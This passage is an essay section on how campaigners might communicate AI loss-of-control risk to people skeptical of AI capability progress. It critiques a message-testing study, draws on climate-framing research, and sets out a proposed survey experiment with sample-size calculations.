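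Some campaigners think the framing of existential risk hardly matters because the subject itself puts people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. The paper names no funder. Its authors work for the agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI.

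An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the results section reports that it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

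The method forces people to rank messages, so something has to come last even if every message works. Without a group that saw no message, the researchers can't show that the warnings about extinction failed to move anyone, or that they did harm. They also didn't count real signatures. Three messages are a small sample of what someone could write about a theme. They report that one unpopular line about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health.

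Trippenbach and colleagues also offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction should fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The second reason also assumes that AI progress will stay exponential. A capability skeptic may understand exponential growth and still expect AI progress to level off.

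The researchers' evidence from public opinion is weaker than they suggest. Concern about losing control of AI has stayed near 60 percent in various polls, which they count against existential warnings, but 60 percent is a lot of people. They also show that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare after well-known warnings, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press covered the deaths of chatbot users. But people search for a news story to learn what happened, and few searches for one phrase don't show that people ignored the warnings. The researchers concede that search data are a limited guide.

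In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk from AI made the risk seem somewhat more credible, which contradicts the claim that people simply dismiss such warnings. But Trippenbach and colleagues may still be right about action, because people who find a distant danger slightly more credible can still be much more willing to sign a petition about their jobs than one about that danger.

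Their advice suits capability skeptics, who can worry about chatbots harming children without expecting AI to become more powerful. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed for such reasons would include safety tests and independent audits that also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs would also be evasive in Soares's sense.

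### What climate communication can teach

Climate campaigners have also had to choose between arguing with doubters and giving them other reasons to act. *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (Bain et al., 2012) tested the second approach. People who denied climate change expressed stronger intentions to act when the researchers presented climate action as a way to create a more caring society, or to promote economic and technological development, than when they presented it as a way to avoid climate risks.

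Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found less encouraging results in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). In two survey experiments, they replaced the usual justification for climate policy, reducing climate risks, with green jobs and innovation, stronger communities or better health. Support hardly changed. They studied the general public's support for policy, whereas Bain's team studied what deniers intended to do, so both results could be right. But together they are a reason not to base a campaign on one promising experiment.

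The closest parallel to the climate experiments in the AI debate is the advice to talk about jobs and children, because these topics give people a reason to act that doesn't depend on the disputed danger. Neither experiment tested anything like a conditional message, which still warns of the danger and sets aside only the question of whether AI will become powerful enough to cause it.

The analogy also fails because capability skeptics reject a forecast on which experts disagree, and they may be right, unlike people who deny that humans are warming the planet. A communicator who treats them as deniers will look for ways around their objections when he should perhaps learn from them. Their doubts may also become outdated within months, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show, so a message that failed in March might work in September for reasons unrelated to its wording.

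The alternative benefits don't transfer well to AI risk either. A climate campaigner can promise new industries along with lower emissions, but someone who wants to halt the training of larger AI models is asking people to give up some technological progress. Safety tests are easier to present as having other benefits, since they could also catch ordinary faults in products.

### The missing experiment

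An experiment designed for capability skeptics would vary two things independently, whether the message includes a concession and whether its main claim is direct or conditional. This gives four versions. They could use these invented sentences:

| Part of the message | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Today's AI systems make careless mistakes and need people to keep them on track in long projects. | Millions of people now use AI systems at work, at school and at home for a wide range of tasks. |
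| Claim | AI systems that can do most skilled work without supervision are likely within twenty years, and the risk that people will lose control of them is high. | If AI systems become able to do most skilled work without supervision within twenty years, the risk that people will lose control of them will be high. |

Between the opening and the claim, all four versions would explain that developers are working to make AI more reliable because customers will pay for systems that need less supervision. This sentence answers the concession. If only the concessive versions included it, the experimenters couldn't tell whether readers had responded to the concession or to the extra argument. All four would end with the same request for independent safety tests. The experimenters should write several sets of messages like these, so that the results don't depend on a single wording. A fifth group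 should read an unrelated text, to show whether any of the versions works.

At least a week before the experiment, the experimenters should ask all participants how likely they think AI is to do most skilled work unsupervised within twenty years, and why. The reasons matter because a concession may help with some doubts and not others. Participants should be able to enter very small probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000, so that changes among skeptics show up in the results.

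After the message, the experimenters would measure the four outcomes separately: how likely readers think a loss of control is if AI gains this ability, how likely they think AI is to gain it, how much they support the tests, and how much they trust the writer. They should also ask readers to guess how likely the writer thinks such AI is, to check whether the conditional misleads them about her beliefs.

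Such an experiment has to be large because differences between versions of a message are usually small. Suppose the experimenters want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people they need in each compared group is

*n* = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The value 1.960 comes from the two-sided 5 percent level, 0.842 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, and 0.1 is the difference between groups, in standard deviations. The earlier total of about 780 participants was for a correlation of 0.10, an effect about twice as large, which therefore requires a quarter as many people.

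| What the experimenters want to detect | People in the four message groups |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 between all direct and all conditional messages | 3,140 |
| A difference of 0.1 between any two of the four versions | 6,280 |
| A concession helping one kind of claim by 0.1 more than the other | 12,560 |

The first comparison needs fewer participants because everyone counts toward it, whichever opening they read. But the participants must all be capability skeptics if the experimenters want to draw conclusions about skeptics. If one American in four qualified, they would have to question about 12,560 people to find 3,140. A well-funded group could afford this, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for one experiment. Testing four outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one effect will appear by chance, so the experimenters should either name their main outcome in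 advance or recruit more people and apply a stricter standard to all four.

The experimenters should question everyone again after two months. If 30 percent don't return, they would need to start with about 4,490 skeptics to keep 3,140. The follow-up would show whether any change lasted, and it could also test whether a conditional damages trust later. A campaigner who, like Ruth, is almost certain that such AI is coming could write all the messages. At the end of the follow-up, the experimenters would tell participants what she believes and ask again how much they trust her. If trust fell more among people who had read the conditional than among those who had read the direct claim, the conditional would have damaged trust in her in a way that a survey taken straight after the message could not detect.
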